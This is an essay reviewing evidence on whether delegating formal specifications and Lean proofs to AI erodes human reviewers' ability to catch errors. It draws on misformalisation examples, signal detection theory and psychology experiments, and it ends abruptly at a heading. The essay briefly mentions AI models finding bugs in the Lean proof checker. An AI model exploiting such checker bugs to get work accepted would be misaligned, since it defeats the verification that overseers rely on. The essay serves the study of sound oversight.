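# Does delegating formal modelling to AI erode the reviewer's ability to find errors?

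## What people check when AI writes a model, a program or a proof

A formal model describes a system in a language with exact rules, so that a person or a computer can work out or prove its consequences. Examples include a set of equations for the spread of an infection, and a list of the states a railway signal can be in with the allowed moves between them. A specification is a formal statement of what a program or system must do. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the specification from the code, which runs, and from the proof, which shows that the code meets the specification.

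Until recently, specialists wrote formal models, verified programs and proofs by hand, slowly, and for only a tiny fraction of software. In 2025 Bursuc and colleagues gave off-the-shelf language models thousands of specifications and asked for code and proof together. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language for verified programs, and on 27% in Lean, a language that mathematicians favour. By November 2026 Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, were offering mathematicians a basic set of prompts for turning any largely self-contained paper of under 150 pages into Lean. Increasingly, an AI system writes the model, code or proof and a person reviews it. The question is whether that person understands the work less well than someone who had written it, and so misses more errors. The answer depends first on what is left for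 a person to check.

### What the machine settles and what it leaves

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in its language. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as both a programming language and a proof assistant. Lean has a large shared library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof goes all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in principle check such a proof by hand, but it has far too many steps for anyone to want to.

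A small trusted program, the kernel, checks every Lean proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that people usually guard against bugs in the kernel by exporting the proof and running it through several checkers written by different people, in the hope that a bug in one is absent from the others. This precaution mattered in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding such bugs and there was a short spike in discoveries. Breitner then wrote a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. He also reports that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. For practical purposes, then, a reviewer can rely on software to check the steps of a proof.

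However, the machine establishes only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Liehr and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee that the statement means what its author thinks it means. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line example in the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of 3 or more. Buzzard writes this in Lean for all natural numbers a, b and c, and Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. A formal statement that the machine accepts although it does not express what its author intended is called a misformalisation.

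People would notice Buzzard's slip as soon as they attempted a proof, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. Trying to prove a statement that is true but too weak would not reveal the problem in this way.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose someone wants a program f that sorts lists of numbers, and writes this specification:

*For every list l, the list f(l) is sorted.*

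Suppose a specification requires a program to return a sorted list, meaning that no item is larger than the one after it, but doesn't require the list to contain the items from the input. A program that always returns the empty list meets this specification on every input, because an empty list has no items to be out of order. Given [3, 1, 2], it returns []. The proof that it meets the specification takes about a line, and a proof assistant correctly accepts it.

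The standard repair, given in the textbook chapter *Insertion Sort*, is to also require that the output be a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains the same items, each the same number of times, in some order. A reviewer who notices the gap might easily ask only that every item in each list also occur in the other. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) describes permutations this way for lists without repeated elements, where the condition is adequate. But if items can repeat, a program could turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3] and still pass. The specification does not mention repeated items, so a reader has to think of them unprompted to catch this.

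*Insertion Sort* has a partial safeguard against a wrong specification. It defines "sorted" twice, once by comparing neighbours and once by comparing every earlier item with every later one, and has the reader prove that the two definitions agree. Agreement raises confidence, but in the chapter's words, "you can't prove that you have the right specification."

Such gaps also occur in real work. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of the specifications that AI had translated between languages for their benchmark and found a few with trivial solutions. Some had lost content in translation, and in others the human author had left something out. Someone proving by hand that a trivial program meets such a specification would probably wonder why the proof was so short, but someone who sees only that the checker accepted the proof would miss that clue.

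### Seventeen million lines

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how much the two kinds of checking can now differ. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. It consists of 175,187 files of Lean code, with about 17 million lines in total, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). At ten seconds a line, a person reading eight hours every day would need about sixteen years to finish it.

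The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct one day after its release. This was possible because people had so little to read. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, and software could check the rest. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several programs checked the exported proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files in use matched the official copies byte for byte, which rules out an altered definition. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 supply the theorems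 that those two cite.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines with identical theorem statements, and Rubinstein reports that it passed every check. At ten seconds a line, somebody could at least look at all of it in 26 working days, but following the argument is harder. The second draft of Rubinstein's own guide to the proof, at 265 pages, still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. A reader today can check the statement and the definitions behind it, but has to rely on the machine for the steps.

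This is also about as easy a case as a reviewer will get, since the statement is short and its definitions are old and well used. Buzzard, on Xena, describes a harder one, a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups (a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry). Its statement depends on around 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in a library that AI wrote, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that the proof went through. That is good evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem false, but it is no evidence against mistakes that would make it weaker, as the sorting example shows.

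Sometimes the mismatch between a paper and its formal code is obvious to anyone who looks. Of 290 results that the AI company OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Buzzard counts around 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI never said that it did). A written proof can also differ from its formal version. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written one.

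AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not fully check unaided. Machine-checked proof can be one such method, but a person must still judge whether the statement being proved is the right one.

### How delegation could weaken that judgement

If the statement is wrong, delegation could make a person reading it less likely to notice. This could happen in three ways, which are easy to confuse.

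Reviewers may know less about a particular piece of work than if they had written it themselves. Whoever writes a sorting specification has to decide what happens to repeated items, and may remember doing so. A reviewer reads a specification in which that decision has already been made, or was never made. Even an expert who is paying full attention could lack the writer's knowledge on the first delegated task.

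Reviewers may also lose general skill over time, because they no longer write specifications or proofs and so lose their feel for where these go wrong. How much that would matter depends on how much skill checking requires. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) argues that some forms of oversight take a small, bounded effort, while others require close to the competence needed to do the work oneself. Substituting a solution into an equation takes little effort, but judging whether the equation suits the problem takes more. Liehr and colleagues place reading Lean statements nearer the easy end, because learning to read them takes far less time than learning to write proofs. If they are right, a mathematician could lose the ability to prove things in Lean and still read short statements well. I doubt that this extends to 5,600 lines of definitions.

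Reviewers may also look less carefully even when their knowledge and skill are intact. They have little reason to look hard when a system is nearly always right, and a large volume of output makes skimming more tempting. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, set groups of AI agents to work on open-ended research and within weeks had more output than they could review. They estimate that a full review would take them months. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

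The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Slowing reviewers down may restore care, but it won't restore a lost skill, and general practice won't familiarise them with the file they are reviewing.

### Why a count of missed errors is not enough

Psychologists who study detection start with a reviewer's hit rate, which is the share of flawed items the reviewer flags, and false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound items flagged by mistake. Both are needed because anyone can reach a hit rate of 100% by flagging everything.

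The usual model supposes that each item gives the reviewer some feeling of wrongness, which varies from item to item along a bell curve. Flawed items have a curve of the same width, shifted upwards. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, and it measures how well the reviewer can tell flawed work from sound work, whatever their readiness to object. The criterion is how much evidence the reviewer wants before calling something an error: the point on the scale above which they object. If z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve, then

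d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

A reviewer who catches 80% of errors and wrongly objects to 5% of sound items has a d′ of about 2.49, because z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.05) is −1.64. The reviewer's criterion is 1.64 standard deviations above the average sound item.

If the same reviewer becomes more reluctant to object, and false alarms fall from 5% to 1%, the criterion rises to 2.33. Sensitivity (d′) is still 2.49, so z(hit rate) is 0.16 and the reviewer catches 56% of errors. A less able reviewer, with a d′ of 1.5 and the original 5% false-alarm rate, catches 44%. A catch rate well below 80% can therefore result from reluctance to object as well as from lower ability.

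Reluctance to object isn't necessarily bad, either. In a file of 1,000 definitions with 20 wrong ones, the original reviewer finds 16 errors and raises 49 false alarms, while the reluctant one finds 11 and raises about 10. A team that has to investigate every objection might well prefer the reluctant reviewer, though any of the five extra missed errors could turn out to be expensive.

To distinguish these reviewers, an experiment has to record how often they object to sound work as well as how many seeded errors (faults put in deliberately to see how many people find) they catch. Even then, d′ can fall without any loss of ability. If the original reviewer keeps the same ability but examines only half the items and approves the rest unchecked, hits fall to 40% and false alarms to 2.5%, which gives a d′ of 1.71.

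| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Measured d′ | Measured criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 1.64 |
| Same ability, reluctant to object | 56% | 1% | 2.49 | 2.33 |
| Less able | 44% | 5% | 1.50 | 1.64 |
| Same ability, skips half the items | 40% | 2.5% | 1.71 | 1.96 |

On these figures, a reviewer who skips half the items looks much like one who has lost skill. To tell the two apart, an experimenter also needs to know which items the reviewer looked at, or to retest the reviewer under conditions that give them strong reason to look at every item.

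## Memory experiments that compare producing with reading

People remember material they produced themselves better than material they only read. Psychologists call this the generation effect, and it is the most obvious reason to expect a reviewer to know a model less well than a person who wrote it. However, beginners often learn more from studying a full solution than from trying to find one, which is known as the worked-example effect. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on how complicated the material is and how much the learner already knows.

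### Slamecka and Graf's word pairs

*The Generation Effect* (Slamecka and Graf, 1978) tested whether people remember a word better when they produce it than when they read it. People who could produce any word might choose ones that are easy to remember, so Slamecka and Graf arranged for everyone to end up with the same words. In the generate condition, each card showed one word and the first letter of another, such as "rapid – f", and the person knew that the two were synonyms. Nearly everyone produces "fast". In the read condition, the card showed "rapid – fast".

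In the first experiment, 24 psychology students each went through 100 such cards, 20 for each of five rules: association (lamp – light), category (ruby – diamond), opposites (long – short), synonyms (sea – ocean) and rhymes (save – cave). Half the students generated and half read, and all of them said both words aloud. They then saw 100 sets of three words and circled the one in each set that had been on a card. Those who had generated the words recognised more of them under every rule, and felt more confident about the ones they got right. Because everyone had to pick one word from every set, the difference can't be due to a greater willingness to say they had seen a word.

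Slamecka and Graf still found the effect when the same 12 students did both tasks, and knowing that a test was coming made no difference. The effect also appeared when students wrote down all the words they could remember, without prompts, over five rounds of study and testing, although it shrank in the last two.

Slamecka and Graf also tested memory for the other word on the card, which people read in both conditions. In a recognition test with 66 rhyming pairs, generating helped only with the word people had produced, which suggests that it did not simply make them pay more attention to the whole card. A recall test with the same pairs was less clear. People recalled 68% of the target words when they had generated them and 61% when they had read them. For the other words, the figures were 53% and 51%. The difference between these gaps of 7 and 2 percentage points was not statistically significant.

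Someone writing a formal specification reads an informal requirement and produces a formula. If the recognition result carries over to this task, writing the formula would help them remember it but would do little for their memory of the requirement. Catching a misformalisation means comparing the two, so remembering only one of them well may not be enough.

### How large the effect is

Bertsch, Pesta and colleagues (2007) combined 445 results from 86 studies in a meta-analysis also called *The generation effect*. They found that people remembered material better when they produced it than when they read it, by an average of 0.40 standard deviations. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 marks, that is 6 marks. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who produced the material would outscore a randomly chosen person who read it about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean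 no effect.

The average hides a lot of variation, and several features of reviewing go with smaller effects. Schindler and Richter (2023), in *Text Generation Benefits Learning*, set out the breakdown that Bertsch and colleagues obtained:

| Condition | Benefit of producing (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| The same people produce some items and read others | 0.50 |
| Separate groups produce and read | 0.28 |
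| People do not expect a test | 0.65 |
| People expect a test | 0.32 |
| 25 items or fewer | 0.60 |
| More than 50 items | 0.09 |
| Test straight away | 0.41 |
| Test after more than a day | 0.64 |

A reviewer who didn't write any of the model is more like a participant in a group that only read. Reviewers also know they are supposed to find problems, which might make them read more like people who expect a test. A real model often has far more than 50 parts. But people maintain models for months or years, and the advantage of producing was larger after a delay.

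A larger meta-analysis, published in 2020, covered 1,653 average scores from 310 experiments in 126 articles. Producing raised memory scores by about 10 percentage points compared with reading. Small experiments tended to show bigger gains than large ones, possibly because some disappointing results were never published, but the gain extrapolated to an infinitely large sample is still 8 points.

The same data give little support to the explanation that producing helps simply because it takes more effort, since easy and difficult production tasks gave almost the same benefit, about 18 and 17 points. If effort isn't the reason, making a review more laborious won't by itself make it more memorable. Another explanation is that people who do both tasks neglect the items they only have to read. This probably accounts for part of the benefit, which was 14 points when the same people did both tasks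 and 7 points when separate groups did them, but it doesn't explain the 7 points found with separate groups.

The benefit also depends on meaning. Producing words gave a benefit of 13 points and producing numbers gave one of 21, but producing nonsense words gave none. Someone who can't yet read Lean might therefore gain little from typing it out. The best-supported explanation is that producing an item makes people think about both the item and its links with other items. This explanation fits the finding that producing helps in recognition tests and in recall with or without a prompt.

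Finally, the benefit depends on how tightly the task constrains what people produce. Some experimenters give only a cue word and let people answer as they like. Others add a rule, such as "give the opposite", and some also supply some letters of the answer. The loosest tasks gave the largest benefit in both kinds of recall test, though not in recognition. Filling a gap in an AI system's draft is a tighter task than writing a specification from scratch, so a team that leaves reviewers a few blanks to keep them involved might see less benefit than the average effect suggests.

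### Where reading does as well or better

In a 2015 experiment with separate groups, Mulligan and Peterson found that readers recalled more words than producers immediately after studying them. Two days later, the readers had forgotten more and recalled slightly fewer words than the producers. In *Processing strategies and the generation effect*, deWinstanley and Bjork (2004) found that people who had experienced the advantage of producing material themselves then read new material more effectively, and producing no longer had an advantage over reading.

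The evidence is also much less consistent for texts, which are closer to specifications than word pairs are. In these studies, producing a text usually means filling in missing letters or putting scrambled sentences back in order. In a meta-analysis, Schindler and Richter found an average benefit of 0.41 standard deviations over reading the intact text.

A popular theory holds that such tasks help only when they prompt thinking that the text doesn't already prompt. In this account, stories lead readers to connect events, so filling in letters helps by drawing attention to single words. Factual texts draw attention to single facts, so reordering the sentences helps by making readers connect them. Schindler, Richter and Mar (2024), in *Does generation benefit learning for narrative and expository texts?*, closely repeated the best-known experiment behind the theory, from 1986, with German and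 English speakers. They found only partial support for the theory, and that support depended on people completing the task almost perfectly.

*Does text generation improve learning from expository text?* (Schindler and Richter, 2025) reports seven experiments with 631 people in total. Participants either read passages or put their sentences back in order. The twelve passages, each six sentences long, were adapted from a psychology textbook. When participants later wrote down everything they could remember about each topic, reordering did not lead to better recall in any experiment, and readers recalled significantly more in four of them. In the experiment with a week's delay, readers recalled 34% of the ideas and reorderers 25%. Six of the experiments also included a multiple-choice test. Reordering led to significantly higher scores in one, reading did in another, and the other four showed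 no significant difference.

Time pressure may account for some of this, since five of the experiments had a limit of two or three minutes a passage. In the two without a limit, people who reordered the sentences took more than twice as long as those who read them, and recalled about as much. The people reordering also restored only 57% to 68% of the neighbouring pairs of sentences on average, and some reported using superficial strategies, such as putting examples last. Someone can produce a correct text this way without thinking much about what it means, and the same is presumably true when they adapt a specification from a similar one.

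A school experiment is perhaps closer to what a reviewer needs. Abel and Hänze (2019), in *Generating Causal Relations in Scientific Texts*, gave 199 high school students a science text. Some had to choose the connecting words, such as "because" or "although", and the others read the complete text. Choosing the words did not improve students' performance on questions that required inferences from the text.

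These studies suggest that small exercises added to a review would not help much. They do not show that writing a specification from scratch is useless, because all the tasks involved restoring someone else's words.

### Worked examples and interacting elements

Since 1985 many experiments have shown that beginners learn to solve problems better by studying worked solutions than by attempting the problems unaided. This worked example effect seems to contradict the generation effect. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller (2015) proposed in *The worked example effect, the generation effect, and element interactivity* that the two effects apply to different material.

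Element interactivity is the number of parts that a person has to hold in mind at once because they make sense only together. Chen and colleagues use the equation x + 5 = 8 as an example. A beginner has to keep track of about nine elements: the five symbols, and the facts that 5 is added to x, that subtracting 5 removes it, that the same must be done to the other side, and that doing so solves the problem. Someone who knows algebra recognises the equation as a familiar type of problem, so for them it counts as one element. Memorising the formula "area = l × h" also involves five symbols, but a learner can memorise them one at a time, and forgetting one doesn't affect the others, so the task counts as one element even for a beginner.

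Chen and colleagues tested ten-year-olds in Chengdu, China, on 11 geometry formulae, and 33 children completed the experiment. All the children studied the formulae for ten minutes. For the next ten minutes, half tried to write them out from their names and diagrams, while the others studied them again. Then everyone wrote down as many as they could on a blank sheet. Those who had practised writing out the formulae scored 0.96 standard deviations higher.

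Four hours later the same children learned to find the area of a shape made by joining two simpler ones. A beginner has to notice a missing line, recognise both shapes, recall and apply two formulae, and add the results. Chen and colleagues count about 20 interacting elements in this task. Some children tried to solve four problems unaided. The others studied a solution, solved a similar problem, and then did the same again. The children who had studied solutions scored 0.65 standard deviations higher on new problems.

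Chen and colleagues then ran a similar experiment with 36 thirteen-year-olds who had learned the material about a year earlier. For them, the area problems involved only about three elements, and producing worked better than reading on both tasks. Researchers use the term "expertise reversal effect" for cases where a method that helps beginners loses its advantage or becomes a disadvantage for more knowledgeable learners. A later experiment with 47 twelve-year-olds, who knew some of the material, gave results in between.

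| Pupils | Elements in the area problems | Remembering formulae | Solving area problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 10, new to the material | About 20 | Producing ahead by 0.96 | Worked examples ahead by 0.65 |
| Aged 12, partly familiar | About 6 | Producing ahead by 0.57 | Worked examples ahead by 0.46 (not significant) |
| Aged 13, taught a year earlier | About 3 | Producing ahead | Producing ahead |

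The experiments behind this pattern were small, and nobody measured how much the children had to hold in mind. The two tasks differed in more than complexity, since one tested memory and the other problem solving. The comparison also mixed producing with reading, because the children who produced formulae had read them first, and those who studied solutions solved half the problems themselves.

### What this predicts for a formal model

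Some parts of a formal model, such as the parameter values in a model of an infection, are nearly independent of each other, like the formulae in the list. These experiments suggest that anyone would remember the values better after entering them than after reading them. Each equation, however, affects what the others imply.

For a beginner, the equations have high element interactivity, so by the worked-example effect, they should learn more from studying a good model than from struggling to write one. If so, delegation could improve a beginner's understanding. But the children studied correct solutions, and a reviewer is needed because the model might be wrong. A beginner who treats a misformalisation as a worked example may learn the mistake.

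The prediction reverses for experts. Someone who has written many sorting specifications can treat "the output is a permutation of the input" as a single idea, much as the thirteen-year-olds could recognise a familiar shape. Experts should therefore gain more from writing than from reading and lose more by delegating, which is a concern because they are also best placed to catch subtle errors.

However, expertise in this sense means familiarity with the particular material. An experienced Lean user who opens the 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions that Buzzard describes knows the notation but perhaps few of the definitions. This reader may be closer to the ten-year-olds than to the thirteen-year-olds, and might do best to start with worked explanations. A firm prediction from the theory would require an estimate of how many of the definitions the reader already knows.

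The larger problem is that these experiments all measured memory, comprehension or problem solving, and none measured how well people find errors. Participants had to remember a word or a formula after it was taken away, whereas a reviewer usually has the file open and needs to notice that something in it is wrong or missing. Remembering the text better may not help much with that.

Remembering the decisions behind a text, such as whether repeated items matter when sorting a list, could help someone find errors in it. Slamecka and Graf's method deliberately removed such decisions by ensuring that nearly everyone would produce the same word. The larger benefit from looser tasks hints that making choices matters, but participants were still choosing between words, and none of their choices was a mistake that someone later had to find. Remembering a decision could also make errors harder for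 a writer to find, because they may see what they meant instead of what they wrote.

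## Experiments on what people retain after handing a task to a tool

Someone who has an AI system write a model expects to keep the model, and probably access to the AI system, so they have little reason to remember how the model works. Psychologists study this as cognitive offloading, the use of a tool or other outside aid to reduce the mental work of a task. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) gives the examples of tilting your head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone to remind you of an appointment.

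In their account, people offload when they expect the aid to do better than their own mind, so the choice depends on how they judge their own abilities. In *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, Hu, Luo and Fleming (2019) found that people learning word pairs saved the hardest ones to a computer, and that their confidence in their memory predicted whether they later used the saved copy. Research reviewed in *Get the unbalance right* (2026) indicates that people also offload more than they need to, and that they offload more if they were able to offload before. If formal modelling is similar, people will delegate most where they feel least sure of themselves, which is often where they are least able to check the result.

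### A copying task with a memory test at the end

Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, ran three experiments with 172 students each. The students copied patterns of everyday objects by dragging pictures into an empty grid on a tablet, and could not see the original and their copy at the same time. A student who looks back at the original after every object or two is relying on the screen, while one who studies it for longer and then places seven objects without looking back is relying on memory. After 20 patterns and two other short tests, the students had to rebuild every pattern from memory.

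In the first experiment, the patterns had 12 objects and the students didn't know that the memory test was coming. Half of them had to wait two seconds each time they wanted to see the original. They looked at it 2.3 times per pattern on average, compared with 3.6 times for students who didn't have to wait. Looking more often made the copying faster (49 seconds per pattern against 55, excluding the waits) and no less accurate. But in the memory test, the students who had looked more often put 5.9 of the 12 objects back in the right place, against 7.1 for the others. The students who waited could have used the two seconds to rehearse, but a statistical analysis suggested that the difference came mostly from how much students relied on the original instead of their memory.

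In the second experiment, Grinschgl and colleagues cut the patterns to eight objects and warned half the students about the test. The warned students offloaded less, copied more slowly and remembered about one object more per pattern. This result doesn't show whether people can offload heavily and still remember, so the third experiment made half the students offload heavily by letting them place only one object per look. They had to look at each 12-object pattern at least 12 times.

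| Condition in the third experiment | Seconds per pattern | Right objects chosen (of 12) | Objects in the right place (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to choose, no warning | 42.6 | 9.97 | 4.69 |
| Free to choose, warned | 45.4 | 10.20 | 5.18 |
| One object per look, no warning | 35.4 | 8.17 | 1.84 |
| One object per look, warned | 45.4 | 9.34 | 4.18 |

Students who had to offload as much as possible remembered very little if they were not warned. Those who were warned scored more than twice as high at placing objects, and did not differ significantly on this measure from students who were free to choose how much to offload. They were still somewhat worse than the free-choice students at picking the right objects out of a set of 24. The warned students also spent ten seconds longer on each pattern than the unwarned students, so extra study time may explain part of the improvement.

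People who review an AI-written specification know that they have to find errors, so they resemble the students in the last row, and their loss is probably smaller than the large one in the third row. The programmers in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* are closer to the unwarned students, because Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) deliberately did not tell them that they would later have to find errors.

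The recovery took time, however. The warned students who offloaded fully were no faster than those who could choose, so a team that delegates to save time may lose some of that saving. The warning was also unusually precise, because the students knew they would have to reproduce pictures and positions. A reviewer knows that a specification may contain an error, but not whether it concerns repeated items, empty lists or something nobody has thought of. Warnings also don't always work. Grinschgl and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people typed trivia statements into a computer, and announcing the memory test made no difference to how many they remembered.

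### Noticing a planted word

*Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* (Risko, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people notice a wrong entry in a file they are consulting. This is closer to a reviewer's work than a test of memory alone, because reviewers normally have the file in front of them. In the first experiment, 72 students listened to lists of about 20 unrelated words and typed them into a computer file. They then counted backwards for 30 seconds, reopened the file and wrote down the words they had heard. While they were counting after the fourth list, the experimenter secretly added a word to the file.

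Every student copied the planted word. When it was in the middle of the list, they were 79% confident on average that they had heard it, compared with 89% for the genuine words. The experimenters then told them that the list might contain an added word and asked them to pick it out. Only 28% could do so when it was in the middle and 53% when it was at the top, though guessing would succeed only about 5% of the time. In a second experiment, 40 students took a further test without the file. They said they had heard the planted word 60% of the time, compared with 66% for genuine words, so consulting a faulty file had apparently given many of them a false memory.

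These students had typed every genuine word themselves only a minute or two earlier. Typing is very different from designing a specification, but the result should worry anyone who writes a specification and then lets an AI system edit it.

Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing the Perceived Reliability of an External Memory Store Reduces Susceptibility*, used the same trick twice, telling people about the first planted word before planting the second. Among 32 students, the share who accepted the planted word fell from 94% the first time to 72% the second. In a larger online experiment, it fell from 78% to 41% among the 80 people who were told about the first word, and from 65% to 58% among the 80 who were not. Pereira (2021), in *Susceptibility to External Memory Store Manipulation*, found that warning people they would later lose access to the file also helped.

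Learning about the first change did not make people noticeably more likely to reject genuine words. Pereira and colleagues conclude that people became better at telling the two kinds of word apart, which would mean higher sensitivity and not just a lower criterion. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the analysis of the first experiment used one genuine word per student per list, and all 32 students accepted it both times. If the students had only become more suspicious, with no change in sensitivity, they would also have rejected more genuine words. Under the bell-curve model, a shift big enough to cut acceptance of the planted word from 94% to 72% could raise these false alarms from 0.1% to about 1.7%. That is roughly half a false alarm among 32 students, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

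### Solving problems after AI help

Copying patterns and typing lists take little skill, but AI systems now do people's reasoning for them. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials of what happens when such help ends, with 1,222 people in the US recruited online.

In the first trial, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. For the first 12 problems, one group had the AI model GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had each problem and its solution, so people in this group could just type "answer?". The other group worked alone. Then the sidebar disappeared, and both groups tried the same three problems unaided. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on correct answers.

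The second trial repeated this with 667 people, and the third gave 201 people reading comprehension questions. In all three, people who had used AI solved fewer of the final problems.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved after AI help | Solved without earlier AI help | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without earlier AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
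| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (difference not significant) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial has a serious flaw. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, because they wanted only people who could do basic fractions. But people with AI could solve 3 problems by copying its answers. These rules removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 with AI, so the group without AI lost many of its weakest members. This could account for the whole result. If everyone excluded would have failed all three final problems, both full groups would average about 55%.

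Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and designed the second trial to avoid it. Everybody first tried three easy problems without help, and the analysis excluded those who solved none or failed the attention check, about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the other. In case the disruption of losing the AI itself affected performance, the people who worked alone had a sidebar of worked solutions they had already seen, which disappeared at the same moment as the AI. The gap between the groups was 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first trial but still statistically significant. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, it was 7 points. For fractions, these are much better estimates than the first trial's.

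Liu and colleagues stress that people gave up more often after using AI. Skipped problems count as unsolved, so the extra skipping could explain up to about half of the gap in each trial. Lack of practice probably explains much of the rest. In the fraction trials, the people without AI had just worked through 11 or 12 similar problems, one of which came up again at the end, and had seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. The AI group may have missed a gain rather than lost an ability, since people are unlikely to forget how fractions work in a quarter of an hour. The difference may not matter much for a reviewer, because delegation takes away this kind of recent practice.

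### Answers and hints

In the second trial, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had access to AI. Because people chose how to use the AI, the difference may not be due to whether they asked for hints or answers.

However, people chose how to use the AI. The remaining 12% reported not using it, and they solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group without AI. Neither group had help, so the difference is probably because more able or keener people chose to ignore the AI. Those who asked for hints may also have differed in this way from those who asked for answers, although the groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start.

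Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, provide better evidence on this point because they gave different groups different kinds of help. Nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey took part, in four 90-minute mathematics sessions according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor, which, according to Knowledge at Wharton, included teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers.

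During practice, grades were 48% higher with GPT Base than with textbooks alone, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. When the students later took a test without AI, those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the textbook group. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that those who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as the textbook group. The trial can't separate the effect of the hints from that of the teachers' input, but it does show that results with AI can be a very poor guide to what people can do alone.

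Help from AI can also improve learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes a trial of 274 people in which those given mathematics help written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those given no help. This fits the worked-example effect, though a beginner who only copies the answer into a box has little reason to study the solution.

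### From fractions to formal models

Reviewers sometimes have to stop reading and work something out, such as by applying a sorting specification to the list [3, 1, 3] to see which outputs it allows. The trials by Liu and colleagues are most relevant to these moments, and suggest that people who have just received a series of instant answers are less likely to do such work, or do it less well. Liu and colleagues think that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take, so working without it feels like more effort than before. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, experts could be affected too, because they can know how to check something by hand and still be unwilling to do it.

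The trials are much weaker evidence on whether experts would miss errors. No participant had to find one, and GPT-5 had the correct solutions, so people were right to trust it. The final problems followed immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts even an hour. Participants earned about three dollars however they performed, whereas a reviewer may be responsible for a railway signal. Someone who has written specifications for ten years can also draw on far more than a quarter of an hour of practice, and only studies over months or years can show whether that expertise erodes.

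The school experiment is more relevant to newcomers. A student who learns formal modelling by asking an AI system for finished models could produce excellent coursework and still be unable to judge a specification without help.

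## Experiments on how people watch over automated systems

A reviewer who knows what a correct specification looks like can still miss an error by not looking closely. Psychologists and engineers studied this problem long before AI systems wrote code, because automation in factories and aircraft had already left many skilled workers watching machines. These workers can become less attentive, though their attention may return as soon as they have a reason to look. They can also lose knowledge, which takes practice to rebuild.

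### Bainbridge's argument

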